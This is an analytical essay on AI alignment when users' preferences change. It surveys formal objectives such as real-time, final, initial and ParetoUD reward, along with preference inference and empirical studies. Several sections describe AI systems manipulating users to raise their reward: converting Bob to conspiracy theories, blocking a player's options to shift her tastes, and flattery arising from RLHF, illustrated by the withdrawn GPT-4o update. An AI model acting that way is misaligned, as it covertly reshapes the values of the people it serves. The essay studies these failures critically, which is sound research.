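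This reply seems to work better for some desires than for others. The man who orders Saturday's dinner to suit the taste he will have by then isn't overruling his present love of curry, because he wanted to enjoy his dinner all along. His desire for curry depends on its own persistence, and Bykvist contrasts such desires with ideals. Someone who wants to be honest wants to be honest later even if he will have stopped caring about it. Fernando's wish to help people in need is probably an ideal, so he can separate it quite easily from his concern for what he will want at seventy. Leila's attraction to music may be partly an ideal and partly a desire that depends on its own persistence, and then it isn't obvious what number to assign it.

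It is also awkward that Leila's present self decides how much weight her later self gets. A defender of the present-aim theory could say that her global utilities are therefore just her present preferences after she has thought about the future. Pettigrew can answer that she might weigh her selves badly, for instance by giving a later self no weight out of laziness. But to show that this is a mistake, he needs reasons for choosing some weights over others that don't come only from what she now wants.

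### When someone else does the steering

Leila at least chooses the weights herself. The question changes when someone else influences the decision through a nudge. A nudge steers people by the way it presents options, without forbidding any of them. For example, an employer might enroll employees in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, said that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves.

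Paul and Sunstein (2019) considered how this test works when the nudge changes the person doing the judging. Asking whether she is better off by her own later judgement works well enough if she is nudged into saving and is pleased with her pension at seventy. But suppose a university steers an undecided student towards law and she becomes a lawyer who is glad of it. If it had steered her towards medicine, she would have become a doctor who was glad of that. Both nudges pass the test, so it can't help the university choose between them. Her approval in each case is also partly a result of the nudge, so a nudge that made her content with much less than she had hoped for would pass too.

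Pettigrew (2022) draws on his account of weighted selves to look for another test. Applied to a nudge, that account would combine the person's values before the nudge with those she would have after it, so her later approval counts but isn't decisive. The pension does well whatever the weights, provided she wanted a comfortable old age when she was young. Steering Leila into law does well only if her present self has a weight below 4/7.

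The university could still get the answer it wants by giving nearly all the weight to the lawyer Leila would become. One safeguard would be to require that a nudge be good for the person by both her earlier and her later values. But this would block some changes that people would have good reason to welcome. A teenager who despises classical music might come to love it after his school puts him in the choir by default, though by his present values the school shouldn't do so. If the school needed his agreement beforehand, his existing preferences could block the change even if they were narrow or, like the preferences Elster worried about, came from having few options. But if his later approval were enough, anyone who could change a person's values could use the result as permission. Leila can reasonably give her later self enough weight to choose law, but it doesn't follow that the university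 may choose those weights for her.

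## What an AI should optimise when its user's preferences change

An AI assistant can steer its user a little in every conversation without anyone having decided that it should, whereas a university that steers a student towards law does so once, and somebody has to decide on it. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food and later withdrew the instruction. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The best policy for that objective is then to soothe her. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her if she had foreseen it when she gave her first instruction.

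### A user with several reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to take the actions that earn the highest score, called reward. The usual model, a Markov decision process, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

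In Carroll and colleagues' model, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the user has a different reward function for each "cognitive state" he may be in. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how he evaluates events, such as his preferences, beliefs and moods, so it is close to what we have been calling a self. An action can change the user's cognitive state as well as the world. R(θ, x_t) is the score that self θ gives to what happens at step t. A self can score events that happen while the user is a different self. For example, a sober man can have views about what his friends should do with him once he is drunk.

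If every self the user could become would score the same policy highest, the designer seems to have an easy choice. Otherwise, the situation is normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to decide which selves' scores count.

To say that an AI system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with doing nothing. A policy influences the user if it changes how his reward function develops, or how likely it is to develop in various ways. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user, even if that influence is only a side effect.

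Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen an objective, a single reward function can always express it, provided that the description of the world includes the user's self and the whole history. But this doesn't help with choosing the objective.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to or remains his natural self. His two selves score the actions as follows.

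| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he has come to believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he has stopped believing them. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

The real-time objective scores each step by the self that Bob is when the step begins, and adds up the results:

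Σ R(θ_t, x_t)

An AI could judge each moment by the preferences its user has at the time. This is attractive because the user at that moment seems best placed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, since they count clicks and other engagement as they happen.

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show theories throughout |
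|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses 110 in the first step and gains 90 in each later step. Mixing the two actions does no better, so the AI converts him if there are three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user with two possible selves, where the change is predictable and irreversible. If the changed user can average a higher score per step than he ever could unchanged, every optimal policy changes him once the horizon is long enough, because the later gains eventually outweigh any initial loss. Bob falls outside the theorem because he changes back when the AI stops, but the same reasoning explains his case.

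Changing the scores may not rescue real-time reward. A defender might say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should score it at −10,000. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could go on giving more extreme scores forever.

Adding the scores also assumes that both selves use the same scale, which was a problem for Leila's 4 and 9 too. Suppose a user's first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while his changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximises the sum would therefore influence him against both selves' preference, only because his changed self gives everything higher scores. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the selves' agreement.

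Real-time reward can also lead an AI to create adaptive preferences. In a cooking video game, a robot helps a human player, who can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups. She comes to enjoy whichever task she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so she can earn up to 3 points of enjoyment per soup if she enjoys handling onions, but only 1 if she enjoys deliveries. If she starts out liking deliveries, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and handles onions. Like the fox, she would come to prefer what was still available, but the robot would have removed the alternative in order to change her preference.

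### Judging by the last self or the first

People often judge better in hindsight, so a designer might let the user's last self score everything:

Σ R(θ_H, x_t)

Under this final-reward objective, the AI converts Bob even if it has only one step. Showing him a conspiracy theory turns him into influenced Bob, who scores the step at 100, while doing nothing leaves him as natural Bob, who scores the step at 10. The AI compares only these two scores, so natural Bob's objection has no effect on its choice.

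Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare responses after reading them. A response that wins readers over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information may then score well. They suggest this helps explain sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

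A designer who wants to remove the reward for changing people might instead use only the first self's scores:

Σ R(θ_0, x_t)

Under this initial-reward objective, the AI leaves natural Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learnt his reward function, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his natural self by chance, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because as long as he is influenced, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

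An AI that ignores later selves can still create them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10. Because his first self wants him to be a poet, the initial-reward objective requires the AI to push him into poetry and keep him there. The AI changes his preferences but gives the new ones no weight, and it makes him miserable for as long as it runs. Chinara also worked towards a novel that she would stop caring about, but that change didn't make her miserable.

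In another example with the same structure, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. If the AI makes him anxious about dehydration, he will aim for three and drink two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he is worried and still falls short.

The initial-reward objective resembles Parfit's present-aim theory applied once, at the start. One could also apply the theory afresh at every step, so that the AI always serves the user's current self. The forum post *static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI should follow what people want now, not what they wanted when developers trained it. Built in one way, such an AI would stop showing Bob conspiracy theories if he drifted back to his natural self, but it wouldn't help him drift back. It might also treat Derek absurdly, pushing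 him into poetry, letting him quit once he hated it and, if quitting restored his ambition, pushing him in again. Like the man trading bread and wine, Derek would approve of each step when the AI took it but end up no better off.

### Trying to leave people as they are

A designer who worries about lock-in could use the selves the user would have had without the AI:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, x_t)

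The inner sum averages over the selves he might have been at step t, weighted by how likely each was. This natural-shifts objective lets people outgrow their old preferences. Under it, the AI leaves Bob alone, because he would have remained his natural self. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the AI still pushes him into poetry and makes him unhappy. The objective also gives the AI no reason to help people improve in ways they wouldn't have by themselves. If a man would have become a gambler without the AI, the AI has to serve the gambler's preferences.

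Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, constrained real-time reward, which keeps the real-time sum

Σ R(θ_t, x_t)

but allows only policies under which the user's reward function develops exactly as it would have without the AI. This rules out influence by definition, and leaves both Bob and Derek alone. It also rules out much that people want AI systems for. A tutor that taught a bored pupil to enjoy algebra would break the rule, and so would a therapy chatbot that helped someone care less about other people's approval. In many situations the only permitted policy may be to do nothing.

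The myopic objective considers only the present step, as scored by the present self:

R(θ_t, x_t)

The hope is that an AI that never looks ahead won't try to change people to get later rewards. With natural Bob, it chooses a reward of 10 over −100 and leaves him alone, but with influenced Bob it chooses 100 over −100 and keeps him a conspiracy theorist. It also pushes Derek into poetry, because his ambitious self approves of that step.

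### Why a shorter horizon isn't enough

Shortening the horizon helps with Bob, since an AI that planned two steps ahead and replanned after each step would never convert natural Bob. But this depends on the numbers. If influenced Bob scored conspiracy theories at 130, converting him would earn −100 + 130 = 30 over two steps, more than the 20 from not converting him, so the AI would convert him.

A short horizon can also create influence incentives. A misleading headline attracts a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and an AI that optimises only one step ahead ignores that loss. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. With a longer horizon, however, a system might learn to get people addicted, which takes more than one step.

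In one of their worked examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The reward is then 9 and falls by 1 with each further step, eventually becoming negative.

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | influence isn't possible yet |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
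| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The system scores higher by influencing the user at horizons from 6 to 15, but not at shorter or longer ones. A real system could influence people in many ways, each raising its score at different horizons, so a designer who changed the horizon to remove one incentive might introduce another.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. That time depends partly on what the system recommends next. If developers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect data on what users do and retrain the predictor, each round improves the system's choices for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the system would end up with the same policy as one trained to plan ahead. Real predictions are less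 accurate, and companies also filter and reorder recommendations, so it isn't known how close actual systems come to that policy.

### One true self, or a veto for each

If changing one's preferences is a mistake, the designer should find the self that isn't mistaken and use its scores throughout. This is the privileged-reward objective, where θ_p is the chosen self:

Σ R(θ_p, x_t)

Carroll and colleagues connect this objective with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They accept that the objective works well if the designer picks the right self. The AI leaves Bob alone if the designer privileges natural Bob, and converts him if the designer privileges influenced Bob.

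But a designer can't tell which self to pick from the claim that changing is irrational. Bob may have made a mistake when he became a conspiracy theorist, or he may have corrected one. Elster's 1983 theory would be more useful because it concerns how a preference arose, but it doesn't supply the missing scores. Privileging a self also doesn't guarantee that the user will remain that self. For example, if the designer privileges ambitious Derek, the AI turns him into the unhappy poet.

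If changing isn't a mistake, someone has to weigh the two selves against each other. Pettigrew's method for Leila would average the score of Bob's present self, given a weight w, with that of the later self each action creates. Influence is then worth

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

and doing nothing is worth 10, because Bob then remains his natural self. The AI converts him if w is below 0.45. Leila could choose her own weights, but here the designer chooses them for Bob.

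Developers may also set weights without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a fixed mixture of different selves' scores amounts to a privileged reward. If a company combines feedback from many people in many moods, and its system can't tell the moods apart, the system may optimise a mixture that nobody chose.

Carroll and colleagues' other proposal, which they call ParetoUD, avoids choosing weights by giving every self a veto. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every self the user could become expects at least as high a total from it as from inaction:

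E[Σ R(θ, x_t) under the policy] ≥ E[Σ R(θ, x_t) under inaction], for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be made better for any of the user's selves without being made worse for another. This extends Pettigrew's test that a nudge should seem good both before and after it happens. The selves don't need to share a scale, because each compares policies by its own scores.

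For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to take up either career. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then prefer it to the other. But Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, and would still think so as a cook or as a teacher. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to recommend either career, but doesn't determine which.

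Under ParetoUD, the AI does nothing for Bob or Derek. This seems right, but the rule can also block help, because it gives a veto to every self the user could become, including selves that only manipulation would produce. Suppose natural Bob asks for a course on how to check sources, and his influenced self would hate the idea. That self could veto the course even if the AI never showed Bob a conspiracy theory. Most people would want Bob to have the course.

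### The personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she has energy, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

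Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions change her in the same way, so any objective that depends only on the mathematics must treat the two cases the same way. The table shows what the eight objectives require over three or more steps if Bob starts as his natural self, Diana starts tired and Derek starts ambitious.

| Objective | Convert Bob and nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
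|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes |
| Privileged | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | No | No |

(On the last step, the final-reward objective lets Derek stop, presumably so that he regains his ambition and looks back on his poetry with approval.)

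None of the eight objectives would have the AI nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If we think it should do both, we could choose a different objective for each person, but an AI system that might meet either would need one objective for both. Carroll and colleagues say that no other objective based only on the mathematical structure would give both results either. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace. But anyone who judges the two cases differently must be relying on something outside that structure.

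One could object that the model leaves out too much. Conspiracy theories are usually false, and exercise is usually healthy. If Bob's new preference depends on false beliefs, his change is at least partly derived, and correcting those beliefs might reverse it. Diana's change depends on how much energy she has. A fuller model could include these facts and treat the two cases differently.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant. Their methods produce scores, and very different situations could produce similar scores. Even with a full description, the designer would still have to decide that a preference based on a falsehood should count for less, or that health should outweigh Diana's wish to rest. The thin theory of rationality, which requires only consistency, doesn't justify either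 decision.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants, through practical goals and lasting commitments, to abstract values. Diana's reluctance to get up looks like a short-term want, but she may also have a lasting commitment to staying fit. If so, the nudge supports that commitment over the short-term want, whereas the conspiracy theories may replace some of Bob's deeper commitments.

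This seems a better description than a single score, but it doesn't show that the deeper layer should always take priority. Watson's objection to giving second-order preferences special authority applies here too. Diana may be committed to an exhausting ideal of fitness, and her wish to lie down may be more sensible.

Kanwal and Tran also want designers to stop treating preferences as a fixed target and to regulate how AI systems affect the development of preferences. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent and well grounded in knowledge, that people endorse on reflection, and that leave them safe from manipulation and more capable. Bob's conversion probably isn't well grounded. But influenced Bob might endorse it on reflection, so a designer, like Bruckner, would still have to say whose endorsement counts.

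### What the model assumes

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function the user might have and what would cause him to change from one to another. In practice, developers would have to learn this, perhaps by observing many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues think the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even a designer who knew all this would have to choose which of the user's selves to optimise for.

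Learning the scores may also change them. Kanwal and Tran cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the probabilities were the same. If a system asks a user what he wants, its choice of words can affect the answer.

Several of the objectives also depend on what doing nothing means. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random or having no platform at all. A user might develop differently in each case, so a policy could count as influence when compared with one of these baselines but not with another.

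The model doesn't let users directly score changes from one self to another. Natural Bob can score the conspiracy theories at −100, but he can't separately say that he objects to having his mind changed by stealth but would accept persuasion by argument. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include such preferences.

Their examples are simple and use invented scores, so they show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would with real people. They are somewhat hopeful because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of which self to serve. An AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. But an AI system that misjudges what people want could repeat the mistake with millions of them, far more than a friend could affect.

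Carroll and colleagues model a single user and suggest that the same approach could describe a society whose values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population and examines how the effects of stronger or weaker AI alignment depend on changes in the environment, who is connected to whom, and how much people differ. An assistant that adapts to each user's present preferences can fail to allow for changes in society as well as in the user.

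The eight objectives also assume a designer who wants only what is good for the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns what one person wants could gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically useful directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to be serving the user's own wishes. A food-delivery company that ran Alice's assistant would profit from soothing her worries about her health, and could cite her satisfaction as evidence that the assistant was doing what she wanted.

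## Telling a mistaken change from a real one

Elster and Bruckner both think that some of the preferences people acquire are irrational and others aren't, though they disagree about which. If an AI system could recognise the irrational changes, it could disregard them and act on the rest. When Alice asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse it, she may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided that she was worrying too much about her health. The assistant should presumably refuse in the first case and order the food in the second.

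### Temptation as a bias

Software that learns what people want often infers it from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour, usually on the assumption that she chooses well apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that many mistakes are systematic. If a man smokes every day while wishing he could quit, such a program may infer that he values smoking.

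Their main example is a woman looking for lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to where she started. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting explains her route. Suppose donuts give her a benefit of 12 as soon as she reaches a shop, while lunch at the cafe gives her a benefit of 24 one step after she arrives. As before, value = amount / (1 + delay).

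| Where she is | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on her route | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 / 4 = 3 | 12 / 5 = 2.4 | 24 / 7 = 3.4 |
| Outside the shop on her route | behind her | 12 / 1 = 12 | 24 / 3 = 8 |

She sets out for the cafe because it looks best when she leaves, but she changes her mind at the shop door. A second woman with the same tastes foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

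Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own lapses and how erratic they are. It then applies Bayes's rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

In one test, a woman eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once, by the long detour. Counting visits suggests that she prefers donuts, but the program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because the detour makes little sense unless she was avoiding temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, though, so people in general may be evenly split.

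Their other experiments show that an observer's explanation depends heavily on what the observer already assumes. In one, people had seen the woman go to the cafe twice before and were told she knew the area. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the donuts. In another, people without this background more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer shop, or liked the other shop's donuts better, and the program's ranking was similar.

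The program also assumes that a person's underlying tastes stay the same. Suppose a woman eats at the cafe all spring, then loses her taste for vegetables and buys donuts all summer. The program can attribute the donuts to temptation, false beliefs or erratic choice, but not to her change of taste. A designer could add changes of taste to the list of possibilities, but would then have to decide in advance how common they are, and much behaviour would fit both a change of taste and one of the other explanations.

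### Why behaviour can't settle the question

More data might seem to be the remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it isn't. They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, so

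p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Here are three accounts of a woman who always buys donuts.

| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts | She picks what she wants most | Buys donuts |
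| To avoid donuts | She picks what she wants least | Buys donuts |
| Nothing in particular | She buys donuts whatever she wants | Buys donuts |

Watching her for longer won't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

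−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If we reverse both the wants and the planning in a program that models a person, it predicts the same behaviour and is barely more complex. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite by choosing the simplest theory.

A preference for simplicity also favours the theory that she has no biases. An observer can give a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and describe her as perfectly rational. A realistic account is longer because it must specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their case with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The proof about reversed wants doesn't depend on it.

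The result also applies to changes over time, because a policy can include how someone's behaviour depends on her past. Three observers can predict the same behaviour from Alice but disagree about what she wanted. One might say that she wanted to be healthy all along and gave in when she ordered fast food. Another might say that she always wanted the fast food, and that her first instruction was a lapse in a moment of guilt. The third might say that her wants changed.

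People do often agree, however, about which of someone's choices were lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them would let a program work out the rest. An obvious candidate is that people usually mean what they say about what they want. An AI that accepted this could ask Alice which request was the lapse, but it would still be relying on an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour that the AI has to interpret.

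We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game. She may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure she followed, we would see whether she relied on the cards or on his confidence, and whether she stayed in because she expected to win or to lose. To do this with a human, we would first have to know what the relevant brain states represent.

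People also agree on these assumptions less than this approach requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. The order of the questions can also affect how people assess their own values. A developer who builds in one set of assumptions therefore favours some people's views over others'.

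### What people would want if they knew more

A designer could ask what people would want if they made no mistakes, instead of identifying each mistake. The best-known version of this approach is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

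For one person, this is a way of choosing which self's preferences the privileged-reward objective uses. It seems to work for Bob. If he knew more, he would presumably see that the conspiracy theories were false, and so would influenced Bob. Both selves would then want him to read something else.

The method works less well for Leila, who is choosing between law and music. She could learn everything about both careers and still find music more attractive, while the lawyer she might become, equally well informed, could still prefer law. The answer would then depend on which of them the AI extrapolates from. If the AI acts only where idealised wishes agree, it will leave the decision to her. That is probably wise, but the method can't determine which preference the AI should serve.

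An idealised self also resembles the well-informed friend in Arntzenius's argument, whose advice you should take if he wants what you want. Learning more and thinking longer could change the things someone wants for their own sake, and then she may have no reason to defer to her idealised self. It is also unclear where the extrapolation should start. If it starts with what the obedient wife wishes she were like, it may make her more obedient.

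Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that methods for cleaning up preferences depend on standards that a ranking of options can't supply, such as what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice unreliable. They want AI systems to represent people's reasons as well as their rankings, for example that a woman looks after her health in order to be there for her children. If Alice had given a reason like that, then when she ordered the fast food, her assistant could ask whether it still held. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

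### Kidneys and second thoughts

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their minds about a serious moral question when no AI is trying to influence them. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how long they had waited, how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank, and whether they had committed violent crimes.

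The study had up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session contained 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five.

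On average, people changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient than when some considerations favoured each. People who took more features into account were less consistent, and so were people who thought for longer.

Many of these reversals can't be changes of moral outlook, since someone who prefers patient A and then patient B within a 22-minute session was probably undecided or distracted. The measure of consistency is the proportion of times a person gave her more frequent answer, so it can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from indecision. A woman who chose A in her first five answers and B in her last five would score 0.5, though she may have changed her mind for good. A man who tossed a coin each time and got five of each would get the same score.

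Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how closely each person's models agreed across sessions. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They then divided people into four groups.

| Group | Number of people | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady model | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
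| Steady answers, changing model | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Unsteady answers, steady model | 55 | Went on using many features |
| Unsteady answers, changing model | 153 | Kept changing how much each feature mattered |

The changes affected AI systems trained on the answers. For the two kinds of neural network that learnt from one person at a time, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the individual networks in every group. One kind of individual network also became less accurate over time for the least steady people in three of the four tests, and the result of the fourth fell just short of statistical significance.

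Some of the extra error was unavoidable, since no system can reliably predict random choices. The growth in error over time is better evidence that people changed, because randomness alone would make the next session as hard to predict as the final one.

Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from reflection and experience, and to ignore changes from tiredness, inattention or bias. But their data don't separate the two, because both can produce the same choices. People who relied on fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have got bored and started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

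The study covered only days, and someone followed for a decade might change far more. The participants were also members of the public who knew that no patient was waiting, and a transplant doctor might answer more consistently.

### Information, origins and endorsement

Even if an AI could find out as much as it liked about a change in preferences, it would still need a test for whether to respect the change. Researchers have proposed several.

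Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider serving the preferences a person would have if she were better informed, which they regard as a partial solution. This test deals with derived changes, which may include Bob's, and it could be extended to what people would want after thinking harder. But if someone's informed preferences change through drift, by choice or through an experience like parenthood, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the new ones are better informed than the old. The test therefore doesn't help with most of the changes that philosophers disagree about.

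Nora Ammann (2023) looks instead at the process that produced the change. Someone who practises the piano to appreciate music has directed the change herself, while someone whose tastes an advertiser secretly altered has not. This follows Elster, who objected to preferences with the wrong sort of causal history. To apply this test, an AI would need to know that history, which a record of choices seldom contains. Its designers would also have to say which processes are acceptable, which may be difficult because a teacher who makes algebra exciting may use many of the same techniques as a company that makes gambling exciting.

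Edelman and colleagues mention a further test when they contrast changes that a person would endorse on reflection with those that come from outside pressure or manipulation. The appeal to endorsement follows Bruckner, and it is practical because an AI can ask the person. It still has the problem that whatever changed the preference may also have changed how the person judges the change.

The tests disagree about several people from earlier sections.

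| Change | Would it survive better information? | Did it arise acceptably? | Does the person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob comes to want conspiracy theories | Probably not | No | Yes, while he believes them |
| Marta comes to prefer teaching, partly from the pain of failing | Yes | Elster would doubt it | Yes |
| A man wants a watch because of a secret campaign, and shrugs when he finds out | Yes | No | Yes |
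| The fox stops wanting grapes he knows are sweet, and thinks this silly | Yes | No | No |

An AI that required a change to pass all three tests would be safe from most manipulation, but it might refuse to accept that Marta now likes teaching. If it required only one, it would have to accept every change in the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a more formal test for manipulation. An AI overrides what a person wants if it puts her in a situation where she acts badly by the standard of her own reward function. An advertisement fails the test if it gets her to buy something she has no use for, but passes if it tells her about a useful product. The test takes her reward function as given, so it can't show that her old one was right. It also has no neutral starting point, because leaving her with her ordinary faults counts as overriding her if the AI could have made her more rational.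 Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model has no place for mental integrity or self-determination.

They also show how a small doubt about what someone wants can give an AI a reason to manipulate him. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a user's present wants are his real ones and allows a 1% chance that whatever he wants after being influenced is just as real. Leaving him alone is worth 10. Influencing him is worth 9.5 by his present wants, since it does little harm, and 100 by the new ones, because the AI can choose wants that are very easy to satisfy. The expected value of influencing him is

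0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4

so the AI does it. Designers often recommend that an AI remain uncertain about what people want, but here the uncertainty creates the problem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, rather than to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant would let its user's values grow through reflection, choice and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. This accommodates Marta and the opera lover. But people would still have to agree on what counts as manipulation, and they would face the same borderline cases in doing so.

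### How AI systems already influence people

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily. The Verge reported that OpenAI used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and that the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People can approve of a reply that does them no good, so the update is a real case of the problem with Alice's soothing assistant.

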